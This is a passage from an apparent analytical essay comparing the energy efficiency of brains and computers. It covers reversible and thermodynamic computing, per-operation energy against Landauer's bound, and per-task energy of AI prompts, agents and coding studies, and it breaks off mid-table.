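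The adder result, the one that matters for computing, is modest. The chip used a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, well behind the leading edge, and moving an ordinary design to a newer process could save as much energy. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. Vaire argues that its kind of logic could be orders of magnitude more efficient than conventional logic. Even a hundredfold saving would require a recovery factor of 100, and the adder's measured factor was 1.41. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's hardware as a proof of concept.

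### Computers that run on thermal noise

Thermodynamic computers also save energy by working at about the same energy as the random motion of heat and letting that motion affect them. Ordinary chips use signals strong enough to overwhelm it. In *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, Whitelam (2026) simulated a thermodynamic computer with 74 units, each of which could be a fluctuating voltage in a small circuit. Ten units represented the digits 0 to 9.

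The simulated device classifies a picture of a handwritten digit by switching on forces between its units, along with forces from the picture's 784 pixels. Training sets the strength of each force beforehand. The units drift for a fixed time, and the output unit with the highest value gives the answer. The device was right 97.25 percent of the time, about as often as a simple neural network. Removing the noise would have raised its score only to 97.70 percent.

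Whitelam then asked how much of the device's waste was avoidable. A device like this must produce a minimum amount of entropy to get from its starting spread of states to its final one in a given time. When the forces switched on suddenly, the device produced far more than the minimum. When they switched on gradually, the minimum was at least 61 percent of what the device produced, which is what Whitelam means by operating within 40 percent of the thermodynamic limit. Switching gradually did not reduce accuracy, but the answer took more than twice as long. With stronger forces and added noise, the device could run four times as fast with the same accuracy and efficiency score, but it released four times as much heat per picture.

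Unlike Landauer's limit, this one is specific to one device moving between particular states, and a different device might reach the same answers with much less movement. The calculation also leaves out the equipment that would set some 60,000 forces, feed in each picture and read the result, which could easily use more energy than the units. Success with 74 units doesn't show that the design would scale, because every unit connects to every other, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the connections. Handwritten digits are also an easy test, since a version of the device restricted to simple linear responses still got 90.5 percent right. A built machine running a large language model, with the energy use of all its supporting electronics included, would be much stronger evidence.

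### Whether reversible machines can be fast enough

Physics sets no minimum energy for a reversible step at any particular speed. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed an imaginary computer that runs at full speed and releases no heat. Its signals are hard balls that bounce off one another and off fixed walls, and these collisions carry out the logic. Bennett showed that each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path, so an initial error of one part in 10^15 ruins the calculation after a few dozen collisions. Correcting the paths would use energy, though perhaps much less than the balls carry.

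The more practical case for reversible computing depends on running many slow chips side by side. Halving a reversible chip's speed halves the heat per step, and because the chip also takes half as many steps per second, its power falls to a quarter. Two half-speed chips therefore do the work of one full-speed chip on half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) calls AI the most promising application because AI systems already divide their calculations among many processors. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which shortens the distance data must travel. Vaire's staff expect all computation to be reversible in 15 years.

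Engineers outside the company are more cautious. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow, that adding chips to compensate raises the cost, and that the technology will take a long time to become mainstream. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, thinks Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still sees scaling up as a challenge. *RENESIS* recommends adiabatic circuits for highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. Extra chips also cannot fully make up for slow ones when work has to happen in sequence, as it does when a language model produces each word after the one before, which is how such models normally work.

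Much of this disagreement depends on the price of chips relative to electricity. Suppose a reversible chip costs $30,000, draws one kilowatt at full speed and runs for five years, with electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity costs about $4,400. Replacing it with two chips at half speed saves $2,200 in electricity but adds $30,000 for the second chip, so at these assumed prices slowing down loses money. It makes sense if chips become much cheaper, or if the owner cannot get more power at any price. Fast reversible chips are possible, but very large energy savings require running slowly, which takes a great deal of cheap hardware.

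### Whether living tissue could do the same

Cells already perform reversible steps, but they run them at speeds that take extra energy. In bacteria, RNA polymerase copies about 30 letters a second and dissipates about 20 kT per letter, some 200 times as much as in Bennett's slow example. Cells also erase information when they could avoid it. RNA polymerase running backwards could dismantle an RNA strand while checking it against the original DNA, which would lose no information. Cells instead use other enzymes that break up the strand without checking, which dissipates an extra kT ln 4 per letter. Bennett suggests that the speed and flexibility are worth the extra energy, and that cells may have to work fast to stay ahead of radiation damage, stray reactions and competitors.

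Nerve cells are much further from the limit. Bennett estimated that one nerve impulse uses about 10^11 kT and attributed this to the size of the parts, since moving something large quickly takes a lot of energy, which the cell does not recover. To use Bennett's method, a brain would need signals it could run backwards and a way to recover their energy. No law of physics rules out such tissue, and Bennett's own design for a reversible computer used hypothetical enzymes acting on a long molecule like RNA. But evolution would have to reach this new kind of brain through small changes that each helped an animal survive, while an engineer could design it from scratch.

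Premise 1 holds even without reversible computing, which removes what looked like a fixed limit on energy efficiency. Davidson and colleagues say reversible computing could take hardware efficiency past the roughly three-million-fold improvement that Landauer's bound allows, but nobody has measured a saving anywhere near that large.

Reversible computing gives less support to premise 3, that machines' lead will be permanent. It could make machines more efficient in a way that existing brains cannot copy, but engineered tissue could in principle use it too. A more dependable advantage is that an artificial mind with no deadline could run a thousand times more slowly to save energy, whereas an animal that did so would be killed by predators. But an artificial mind that competes with humans for work also has deadlines, and the sooner it must answer, the less it gains from reversibility.

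## Brains and chips compared per operation

Premise 2 is that artificial hardware uses, or will use, less energy than brains for the same cognitive work. Energy per operation is the easiest part to test, because manufacturers publish the efficiency of their chips and physiologists have measured how much energy the brain uses. But it is hard to decide what counts as one operation in a brain, and estimates differ by factors of hundreds, enough to change whether brains or chips look more efficient.

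### Where the brain's energy goes

The brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, according to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025). In early childhood its share can reach half. Working on a task adds only about 5 percent to the brain's resting energy use.

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. To be able to fire, a neuron keeps most of its sodium outside and most of its potassium inside, like a charged battery. Every signal runs the battery down a little, and pumps in the cell's membrane recharge it by burning ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel.

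In grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses, Jamadar and colleagues attribute about 70 percent of the energy to signalling, including 49 percent to transmission at synapses. The other 30 percent or so keeps the cells charged and alive. In white matter, which connects distant parts of the brain, signalling takes only 18 percent.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated a much lower share for signalling. Lennie calculated that one spike in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. About half of that is used on the receiving side of the synapses and a third in sending the spike along the axon. After subtracting upkeep from the cortex's measured fuel consumption, Lennie found that the remainder could support an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, which put the share for spikes at 13 percent.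 The share depends heavily on the firing rate, because upkeep stays fixed while every extra spike uses more fuel. When Lennie chose every uncertain value to lower the energy used per spike, the rate that the fuel could support rose to 0.94 a second.

Levy and Calvert divided the energy budget another way, between computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, and communication, which includes sending spikes and releasing transmitter chemicals. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020) estimated that the cortex uses 0.2 watts for computation and more than 20 times as much for long-distance communication. Their revised audit, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5, a ratio of 35. These figures count energy delivered as ATP, whereas the usual 20 watts counts the energy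 in glucose entering the whole brain, so they shouldn't add up to 20. The computation estimate halved between versions and depends on which processes count as combining signals and which as carrying them. But the gap is large enough that communication would still dominate even if that division changed considerably.

### Energy per synaptic event

The usual counterpart of a chip's operation is a synaptic event, one signal crossing one synapse. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, estimates how many of these the brain gets from a joule. The calculation is short:

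1. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
2. Neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on average, so between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^14 signals cross synapses each second.
3. Dividing those by 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule.
4. Each event therefore uses between 2.9 × 10^-14 and 2.9 × 10^-13 joules.

Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A synaptic event uses 10 million to 100 million times that much.

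The energy per synaptic event can also be checked using measurements on individual tissues, without starting from the brain's 20 watts. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) found that an average synapse in the primate cortex consumes 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules a second. One ATP molecule releases about 20 kT, the value used by Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki (2025) in *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing*. At 0.7 signals a second, this gives 2 to 3.4 × 10^-14 joules per event, close to the lower of Olin-Ammentorp's two figures.

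Both estimates include the energy the brain uses for upkeep in the energy of its signals. To exclude upkeep, we can divide Lennie's 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike among the 17,500 synapses that an average human cortical neuron makes. This gives about 1.2 × 10^-14 joules per synapse, still four million times the bound. Lennie's low firing rate, by contrast, raises the energy per event. If neurons fire 0.16 times a second instead of 0.7, the same 20 watts is spread over fewer than a quarter as many events, so each uses over four times as much energy.

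Energy per bit is harder to estimate than energy per event. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a classic blowfly study that found a cost of about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit of visual information, some 17 million times the bound. It equates this to 10,000 ATP molecules, but that many molecules would provide nearly 60 times less energy. Even the smaller value is about 300,000 times the bound.

Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, asked where in the neuron the excess arises. A neuron fires when its inputs have raised its voltage by about 16 millivolts. Charging the cell membrane by that amount takes 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If each spike carries 6 bits, as they assume, this is more than ten million times Landauer's bound per bit. Including the inputs that hold the neuron back raises the figure above a billion times the bound.

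Levy and colleagues then separated the neuron's adding-up of its inputs from the work of delivering them. About 5,000 inputs share the 16-millivolt rise, so each contributes about 3.2 microvolts. Heat makes the membrane's voltage fluctuate randomly by about 3.8 microvolts, so the inputs arrive about as small as they could be without disappearing into the noise. They propose that the final step, in which the last few inputs tip the neuron into firing, uses close to kT ln 2 per bit, and that communication accounts for 99.998 percent of the energy. Nobody has measured that step directly, and the calculation assumes that inputs add together, which they admit is contentious. If they are right, evolution has brought one small part of the neuron near the physical limit, while the neuron as a whole remains millions of times above it.

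### Cannell's case that the brain is near a practical limit

The ratio, between 10 million and 100 million, compares the energy of a synaptic event with that of erasing a single bit. If a synapse does something much harder than erasing a bit, the ratio overstates the brain's waste. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that it does, and concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit for a computer of its size. He thinks this matters for forecasts because conventional hardware that matched the brain's efficiency would already have made most of its possible gains. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes three steps in his reasoning.

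Cannell first argues that a switch using only about kT ln 2 per bit is nearly as likely to be wrong as right, and that errors become rare only at much higher energies. In his account, about one switching in a hundred goes wrong at 0.1 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), and a dependable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, over 50 times Landauer's bound. According to the reply, a reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but the machine can recover most of the energy it puts into the barrier. The experiment by Jun and colleagues supports this, since slow erasure took far less work than the height of their barrier. Cannell responded that all conventional computers throw this energy away, and so do brains. He is right about how people and evolution have built computers so far, but thermodynamics does not require this loss.

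Cannell's numbers depend most on treating each synaptic event as an analog multiplication, in which the size of a current represents a number. A current consists of separate charged particles, and random variation in how many cross makes the result less precise. He calculates that a synapse needs about 100,000 particles at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each to match the precision of an 8-bit number. The total is 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, or about half a million times Landauer's bound. He estimates that the whole brain needs a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

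The reply objects that a computer need not multiply in analog form. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally erases at most 16 bits, which requires a minimum of only 0.32 electronvolts. An ordinary circuit has a higher minimum because it also discards intermediate results, erasing 100 bits or more, but that minimum is still thousands of times below the analog one. Cannell's defence is that a digital multiplier also needs so many transistors and wires that at 8 bits it has only begun to beat an analog device. This defence relies on energy estimates for wiring and reliability that the reply also disputes.

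| What the brain's synaptic event is compared with | Minimum energy in joules | Brain's multiple of that minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Analog multiplication at 8-bit precision (Cannell) | 1.6 × 10^-15 | 20 to 200 |
| Digital multiplication that loses 100 bits | 3 × 10^-19 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Digital multiplication that loses 16 bits (the reply) | 5 × 10^-20 | 600,000 to 6 million |
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^-21 | 10 million to 100 million |

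The choice of 8 bits also matters, because by Cannell's own rule each extra bit of precision needs about four times as many particles. He cites measurements that put the average synapse at around 5 bits, where the analog minimum would be 64 times lower. He replies that synapses vary, and that the few most precise ones would account for most of the energy. That could be true, but his result then depends on how many high-precision synapses the brain has, which he does not establish.

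Cannell's other main reason is wiring. He treats a wire or an axon as a chain of segments, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that each segment loses a minimum amount of energy for every bit that passes. This predicts about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) to send a bit one millimetre, which matches real chips well. He applies the same rule to all the brain's fibres, at 10 bits a second, and gets about 1 watt. This requires about a billion metres of fibre, which is plausible, since Lennie's figures imply nearly two billion metres of axon in the human cortex alone.

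But moving a bit does not erase it, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum energy for sending signals through wires. The reply points to a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with little loss. Cannell considers both impractical inside a chip, because light waves are about a thousand times too large and superconductors need deep cooling. These are sensible engineering objections, but future engineers might overcome them.

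In the discussion under the reply, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, he and his critics largely agree on the physics. The brain may be close to the best possible machine that uses analog signals, lossy wires and no energy recovery, and still use hundreds of thousands of times more energy than the physical minimum for the same arithmetic. The limit on that kind of machine would constrain an engineer who copied the brain's design, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that work differently. Cannell dismissed reversible computing partly because almost nobody was working on it. Vaire's chip has since shown a small energy saving, but far too little to overturn his practical point.

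### Whether Landauer's bound applies to brains at all

David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies the thermodynamics of computation, has more basic doubts. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records his view that applying the bound to a brain correctly would take a large research project. Landauer's original formula covers a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, in surroundings at one temperature. A brain takes in new information continually, performs many computations at once and keeps roughly the same entropy throughout. Its bits are also correlated over long distances, so adding up a separate minimum for each could give the wrong total.

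Dividing the brain's 20 watts by Landauer's bound of kT ln 2 per erased bit gives somewhat under 10^22 erasures a second, which Wolpert accepts as a reasonable first upper limit on what the brain could be doing. He expects the true number to be far lower, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send one bit along an axon. Some biology comes closer to the limit. In work he co-authored, the ribosome used only about 100 times the energy set by Landauer's bound. He expects neurons to be much less efficient than that but says he does not know, because nobody yet understands how the brain computes.

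That gap in understanding allows an extreme claim in the other direction. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, conclude that the brain reaches 79 percent of the efficiency Landauer's bound allows. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged on a sphere, whose activity settled into long repeating patterns that depend on exactly when the neurons first fire. Treating these patterns as stored information, they estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The Landauer minimum for that rate would be 2.37 watts, which is 79 percent of the about 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication.

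The result depends almost entirely on the number of operations, which is about 9,000 to 90,000 times the number of synaptic events. Counting them this way assumes that the brain can write and read differences in timing that the simulations only allow. The minimum of 2.37 watts corresponds to erasing 128 bits per operation, the size of two numbers in high-precision arithmetic, which neurons do not perform. Ma and Guo call their limit a rough reference but also treat its closeness to 3 watts as support for their count. That reasoning works only if one already assumes that the brain is nearly perfectly efficient. Measuring how much of the timing information affects behaviour would be a better test.

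### What chips get from a joule

Chip efficiency depends strongly on the precision of the numbers. Sharma gathered these figures for current hardware:

| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer, sustained 64-bit arithmetic | 5.9 × 10^10 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024), peak 16-bit arithmetic | 4 × 10^12 |
| Nvidia R200 (2026), peak 4-bit arithmetic | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| AI hardware in real use, Sharma's working figure | 10^12 |
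| Human brain | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's bound at 300 kelvin, in bits erased | 3.5 × 10^20 |

Low precision saves energy because shorter numbers are much simpler to multiply. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 AND gates, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16. Neural networks tolerate the rounding that shorter numbers require, and much of the recent efficiency gain in AI chips has come from lowering precision. But a 4-bit operation is less work than a 64-bit one, so the rows do not all measure the same thing.

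The peak figures also assume ideal conditions. The two Nvidia rows are for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip saves time by skipping some multiplications by zero. Sharma's working figure, which allows for overheads such as data movement and cooling, is one twenty-fifth of the R200's peak. It may be somewhat low for the newest chips, since he also reports effective efficiencies of 10^12 to 10^13 when they serve AI models in production.

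On these numbers, one operation in real use takes about 350 million times the energy of Landauer's bound, and a 4-bit operation at the R200's peak takes about 14 million times. Synaptic events use energy in much the same range. Other estimates of the gap differ because they count smaller units. Yanagida and colleagues put ordinary digital logic five to six orders of magnitude above the bound, but they count single-bit operations, and a multiplication needs many of those.

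### The cost of moving data

Like the brain, a chip spends much of its energy on communication. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate by Dally and colleagues that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, whereas fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. More efficient arithmetic would therefore save almost no energy in a chip that fetched new numbers from memory for each addition.

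Chip designers avoid repeated memory reads by using each fetched number many times. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, a language model has to combine the text so far with all or most of its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights fills 10 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip can read at most 3.3 terabytes a second from its main memory, so reading all the weights once takes at least 3 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip does all that reading to produce one token, but if a hundred users are waiting, it can read the weights once and apply them to all hundred requests.

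Olin-Ammentorp describes this practice, called batching, with a simple formula. If loading the weights uses energy k, and each request adds energy m, then a batch of b requests uses

energy per token = m + k/b

Suppose loading a model's weights takes 100 units of energy and each request adds 1. A request served alone uses 101 units. Each request uses 11 units in a batch of ten, 2 in a batch of a hundred, and 1.1 in a batch of a thousand. A batch of ten already achieves most of the saving, and larger batches make each user wait longer for the next word, so the best batch size depends on the model and on how long users will wait.

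Batching makes a chip's efficiency depend on its workload. A data centre with thousands of customers can keep k/b small, but a robot reacting to its own surroundings has only one stream of requests. The brain cannot batch either, but it handles a single stream efficiently because its synapses both store the weights and do the multiplying, so only the results have to travel. Cannell estimates that a chip running a network the size of the brain would spend about 3,000 joules reading all the weights once, or 300 kilowatts if it did so 100 times a second. If a thousand copies of the network shared each reading, it would still take 300 watts per copy, 15 times the power of a whole brain.

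Chips are also limited by storage. A synapse can take about 26 distinguishable sizes, equivalent to 4.7 bits, so Olin-Ammentorp puts the brain's long-term capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest memory among the 170 AI chips and systems in the survey he uses is 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less. These figures are capacities, and nobody knows how much of a synapse's size carries useful information. Engineers can link many chips, but the links also use energy.

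### Why two recent comparisons disagree

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known. They point out that a human brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer, but this comparison doesn't account for how much computation each performs. At El Capitan's efficiency, a 20-megawatt supercomputer performs about 10^18 high-precision operations a second, ten times the highest brain estimate Sharma reports. Chiel and colleagues acknowledge that a FLOP has no agreed biological equivalent, so the brain's exact efficiency remains unknown.

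Sharma and Olin-Ammentorp both compare energy use per unit of work and assume a 20-watt brain, but their results differ widely. Sharma estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than AI hardware in real use. Olin-Ammentorp finds that most of the 170 AI chips and systems fall below even the lower brain estimate of 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but that some using 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed that estimate. He thinks the gap may close over the next decade.

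Part of the difference comes from how the brain's operations are counted. Olin-Ammentorp counts one for each signal that crosses a synapse, at 0.7 signals a second per synapse. Sharma uses published estimates from 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second. The low end also counts only signals crossing synapses, but a brain with 10^14 synapses would need ten signals a second at each to reach it. The high end adds slower chemical changes and processing in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Sharma's count is 14 times Olin-Ammentorp's at the low end and about 1,400 times at the high end.

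The rest of the difference comes from the chips. Sharma uses his working figure for hardware in real use. A chart in Olin-Ammentorp's review labels its operations as sustained, but the Lincoln AI Computing Survey, from which the data come, consists largely of peak figures. Combining each count of brain operations with each kind of chip figure shows how much the choices matter:

| | Chip in real use, 10^12 per joule | Chip at its peak, 2.5 × 10^13 per joule |
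|---|---|---|
| Brain as Olin-Ammentorp counts it | Brain ahead 3.5 to 35 times | From chip ahead 7 times to brain ahead 1.4 times |
| Brain as Sharma counts it | Brain ahead 50 to 5,000 times | Brain ahead 2 to 200 times |

The lower left cell is Sharma's comparison. Dividing his figures gives 1.7 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the range he states. The upper right cell resembles Olin-Ammentorp's comparison but uses a newer chip.

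Sustained chip figures are the fairer match for a brain, because the brain's 20 watts is an average that includes idle cells and upkeep. On that basis the brain still leads in both rows, though its lead in the upper row could disappear. If the newest chips achieve 10^13 operations per joule in production, the top of the range Sharma reports, the result lies between a chip lead of about 3 times and a brain lead of 3.5 times. Applying Lennie's firing rate to the whole brain would lower the brain's figure by a further factor of four. The counting method also favours chips, because chip makers usually count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while Olin-Ammentorp counts the corresponding synaptic event as one.

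Counting synaptic events also leaves out the operations the brain avoids. An average neuron receives about 4,200 signals a second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds, and a synapse with no signal to pass on performs no operation. Ordinary AI chips mostly multiply whole tables of numbers, including many that contribute little. Chiel and colleagues cite an analysis in which the energy used by such chips grows with the square of the number of neurons, while the brain's grows only in proportion to that number. A chip that updated 10^15 synapses 100 times a second would perform 10^17 operations a second, which is Sharma's upper figure and over 140 times the number of synaptic events in the same brain. Sharma's upper figure is therefore useful for estimating how much work a conventional chip would do to imitate the brain step by step, while Olin-Ammentorp's count is better for estimating how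 much energy each active connection uses. Neither gives the energy needed to write a paragraph, since a machine may produce the same result by a different method.

### How much further present chips can go

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, estimates that present chip technology can become at most 200 times more efficient. Davidson and colleagues cite this estimate and put current hardware at 10^13 FLOP per joule, which implies a ceiling of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. That is nearly 60 times Olin-Ammentorp's upper figure for the brain, but it is within Sharma's range, which extends to 5 × 10^15.

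The ceiling is for chips running at full efficiency. If real workloads reached only a tenth of it, AI hardware would perform 2 × 10^14 operations per joule, still about six times Olin-Ammentorp's upper figure. Present kinds of chip could therefore overtake the brain in efficiency per synaptic event, even under fairly unfavourable assumptions. But if the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 operations a second, chips at that level would still be about 25 times less efficient than the brain, and overtaking it would require either a different kind of hardware, or software that needs fewer operations.

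## Energy per finished task

Premise 2 is about finished work, so counting operations cannot settle it. A more direct test is to measure the energy used to produce a word, an answer or a working program. Several researchers have done this, and their results differ widely. In one study, programming with AI used about 33 times as much energy as programming by hand. In another, a person used tens of thousands of times as much energy as AI. Most of the disagreement comes from which energy uses the researchers counted.

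### What each side's energy can include

For a person, the boundary can include only the brain, which uses 20 watts, or the whole body, which uses about 100. Someone who works 40 of the week's 168 hours lives 4.2 hours for every hour of work, so counting all of the body's energy toward the job raises the figure to about 420 watts. The widest boundary adds the energy used for the person's home, car, flights and purchases.

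For AI, the narrowest boundary includes only the electricity that the chips and memory use. A wider one adds the data centre's overheads, such as cooling and power conversion. A fuller account would add a share of the training energy, the energy used to make the chips, failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work. None of the studies below includes chip manufacturing.

A comparison is fair only if the two boundaries roughly match. Otherwise it favours the side with the narrower boundary, as when a brain alone is compared with a whole data centre, or a chip alone with an entire human lifestyle.

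### Words and short prompts

The word is the smallest finished unit that anyone has compared. People converse at a median rate of about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, counting two tokens per word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than people did. He counted the brain's full power as energy used for speech, even though a speaker is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body running, because a person cannot switch those processes off.

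Measuring energy per word by speech favors people, because talking is much faster than composing. Someone who writes 1,000 words in an hour uses 72 joules of brain energy per word. Language models also use more energy per word delivered when they write out long chains of reasoning before answering, as many now do. A model that produces ten hidden words for each word of its answer uses about 11 times as much. The models' low figures also depend on batching, or processing many requests together.

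Energy per answer is a more useful measure, and several estimates for short answers are similar. Google puts the median text prompt to its Gemini apps at 0.24 watt-hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large, well-run services, with the middle half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60. They argue that some widely quoted figures are 4 to 20 times too high because those figures are based on hardware that serves users less efficiently than real services do.

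The 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours that an AI prompt takes would run a human brain for 43 to 61 seconds, or a whole body for 9 to 12 seconds. Whether the brain or the AI uses less energy therefore depends on how long the person takes to answer. A person who knows the capital of France answers in about two seconds, using about 40 joules of brain energy, which is a twentieth or less of what the prompt takes. If the person needs ten minutes to look something up, the brain alone uses about 10 to 14 times as much energy as the prompt.

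### Why agents use so much more

These figures describe a typical short exchange, but a growing share of AI use involves agents, which work through a job in many steps, running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* cites an estimate of 50 to 500 watt-hours for a job in which an agent calls a leading model 5 to 50 times. That is roughly 150 to 2,000 times as much energy as a short prompt uses.

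Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy used by eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, a programming agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96 percent of those tokens were stored context that the agent reread at each step, and only 0.4 percent were text the model wrote. His best estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours in total, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt and 600 per typical session.

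The token counts are exact, but the energy has to be estimated because Anthropic, which makes Claude, does not publish energy per token. Hausfather assumed that rereading a stored token takes a tenth of the energy of processing a new one, in line with the price. He then converted tokens to energy using three published methods, which gave results from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. Even the lowest is over 200 times what 1,138 short prompts would use. On the central estimate, his agents used 3 kilowatt-hours a day, more than the 2.4 that a 100-watt body uses. Whether that is efficient depends on how much work they replaced, since a 150-watt-hour prompt uses less energy than a person's body only if it saves more than an hour and a half of work.

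Agents also make averages misleading. Suppose nine prompts use 0.3 watt-hours each and a tenth prompt uses 4. The median is 0.3, but the mean is 0.67, and the one large prompt accounts for 60 percent of the energy. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) found about the same concentration in a simulation of AI use at Australian universities. Multiplying a typical per-prompt figure by the number of prompts people typed gave less than a third of the electricity the simulation estimated for present-day use. The simulation assumes particular hardware and a particular mix of tasks, so the exact share is uncertain.

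### Two studies with opposite results

Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025) produced the figure of 33 in *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*. They took 12 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and used its records to estimate the average time people spent on each, which ranged from 7 to 41 minutes. They then gave the same problems to GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. If its program failed the site's tests, they sent back the errors and let it try again, up to five times in all. If it still failed, they added a human-written hint and allowed up to three more tries. For the half of the problems that GPT-4 still hadn't fully solved, they estimated how long a person would need to finish the job. The AI-assisted method used 20 to 44 times as much energy as the manual one.

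Two assumptions account for most of this gap. For the human, the study counts a laptop drawing 4 watts but not the energy used by the person. For the AI, it counts 11 watt-hours per query, which the researchers estimated without metering. Answering the query uses only 2.2 of those. The other 8.8 are a share of GPT-4's training, which they put at 50 gigawatt-hours and divided among 5.68 billion queries. *UN Scientists*, from the United Nations information centre UNRIC, reports that ChatGPT processes around 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, 5.68 billion queries is less than three days of traffic, so the share of training per query is probably far too high.

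The paper gives enough detail to redo the calculation with different choices about which energy use to include. The AI-assisted method still takes people about two-thirds as long as the manual one, so the comparison should include their energy use for both methods.

| What counts for the person | AI-assisted energy as a multiple of manual, at 11 Wh per query | The same, without training (2.2 Wh) |
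|---|---|---|
| Laptop only | 33 | 7 |
| Laptop and brain | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Laptop and body | 2.1 | 0.95 |

A 33-fold gap becomes a slight advantage for AI when the energy count includes the body and leaves out training. The 12 problems and the failures are the same in both comparisons.

At the other extreme, a preprint, *Per-task energy and water demands of artificial intelligence inference*, counts all the energy a worker consumes as energy used for work. It puts a representative American adult's consumption at 6,666 watts: 1,563 for driving, 1,553 for flying, 1,200 for the food system, 850 for manufactured goods and the rest for the home and public services. Dividing a week of that consumption by 40 working hours gives 467 watt-hours per minute of work, so a 100-minute task uses 46,700 watt-hours. The preprint assigns 1.5 watt-hours to a minute of AI text work. If the AI finishes the same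 task in one minute, the person uses about 31,000 times as much energy.

Almost half of the human figure is travel, including 20,000 miles a year by air. Most of that travel would continue if AI did the work, and a person who never flew could still do the task. The boundary for AI is also much narrower, leaving out the homes, cars and flights of the engineers who build models and run data centres. 1.5 watt-hours would cover a few short prompts, but a job that takes a professional 100 minutes is more likely to need an agent.

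### Professional work, measured

Zeinali and colleagues avoided several of these problems in their metered test of AI models on 220 professional tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. An expert had already completed each task and recorded the time it took. The researchers ran the models on their own machines, 20 tasks at a time, and measured the energy used by the processors and memory, including during waiting time and failed runs. GLM 5.2, the model whose work was worth most, used an average of 0.430 megajoules (119 watt-hours) per task.

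Another language model judged success by comparing the AI's files with the expert's, without knowing which was which. The AI succeeded if the judge rated its work at least as good as the expert's. GLM 5.2 succeeded on about 58 percent of tasks, so it used about 205 watt-hours per success. Human experts agreed with the judge on 23 of the 32 comparisons they checked.

The comparison with people varies widely between occupations because success rates and working times do. The table compares GLM 5.2's metered energy, divided by its success rate, with the energy an expert would use over the hours worked, calculated at 20 and 100 watts.

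| Type of work | AI success rate | AI energy per success | Expert's hours | Expert's brain | Expert's body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 69% | 199 Wh | 6.11 | 122 Wh | 611 Wh |
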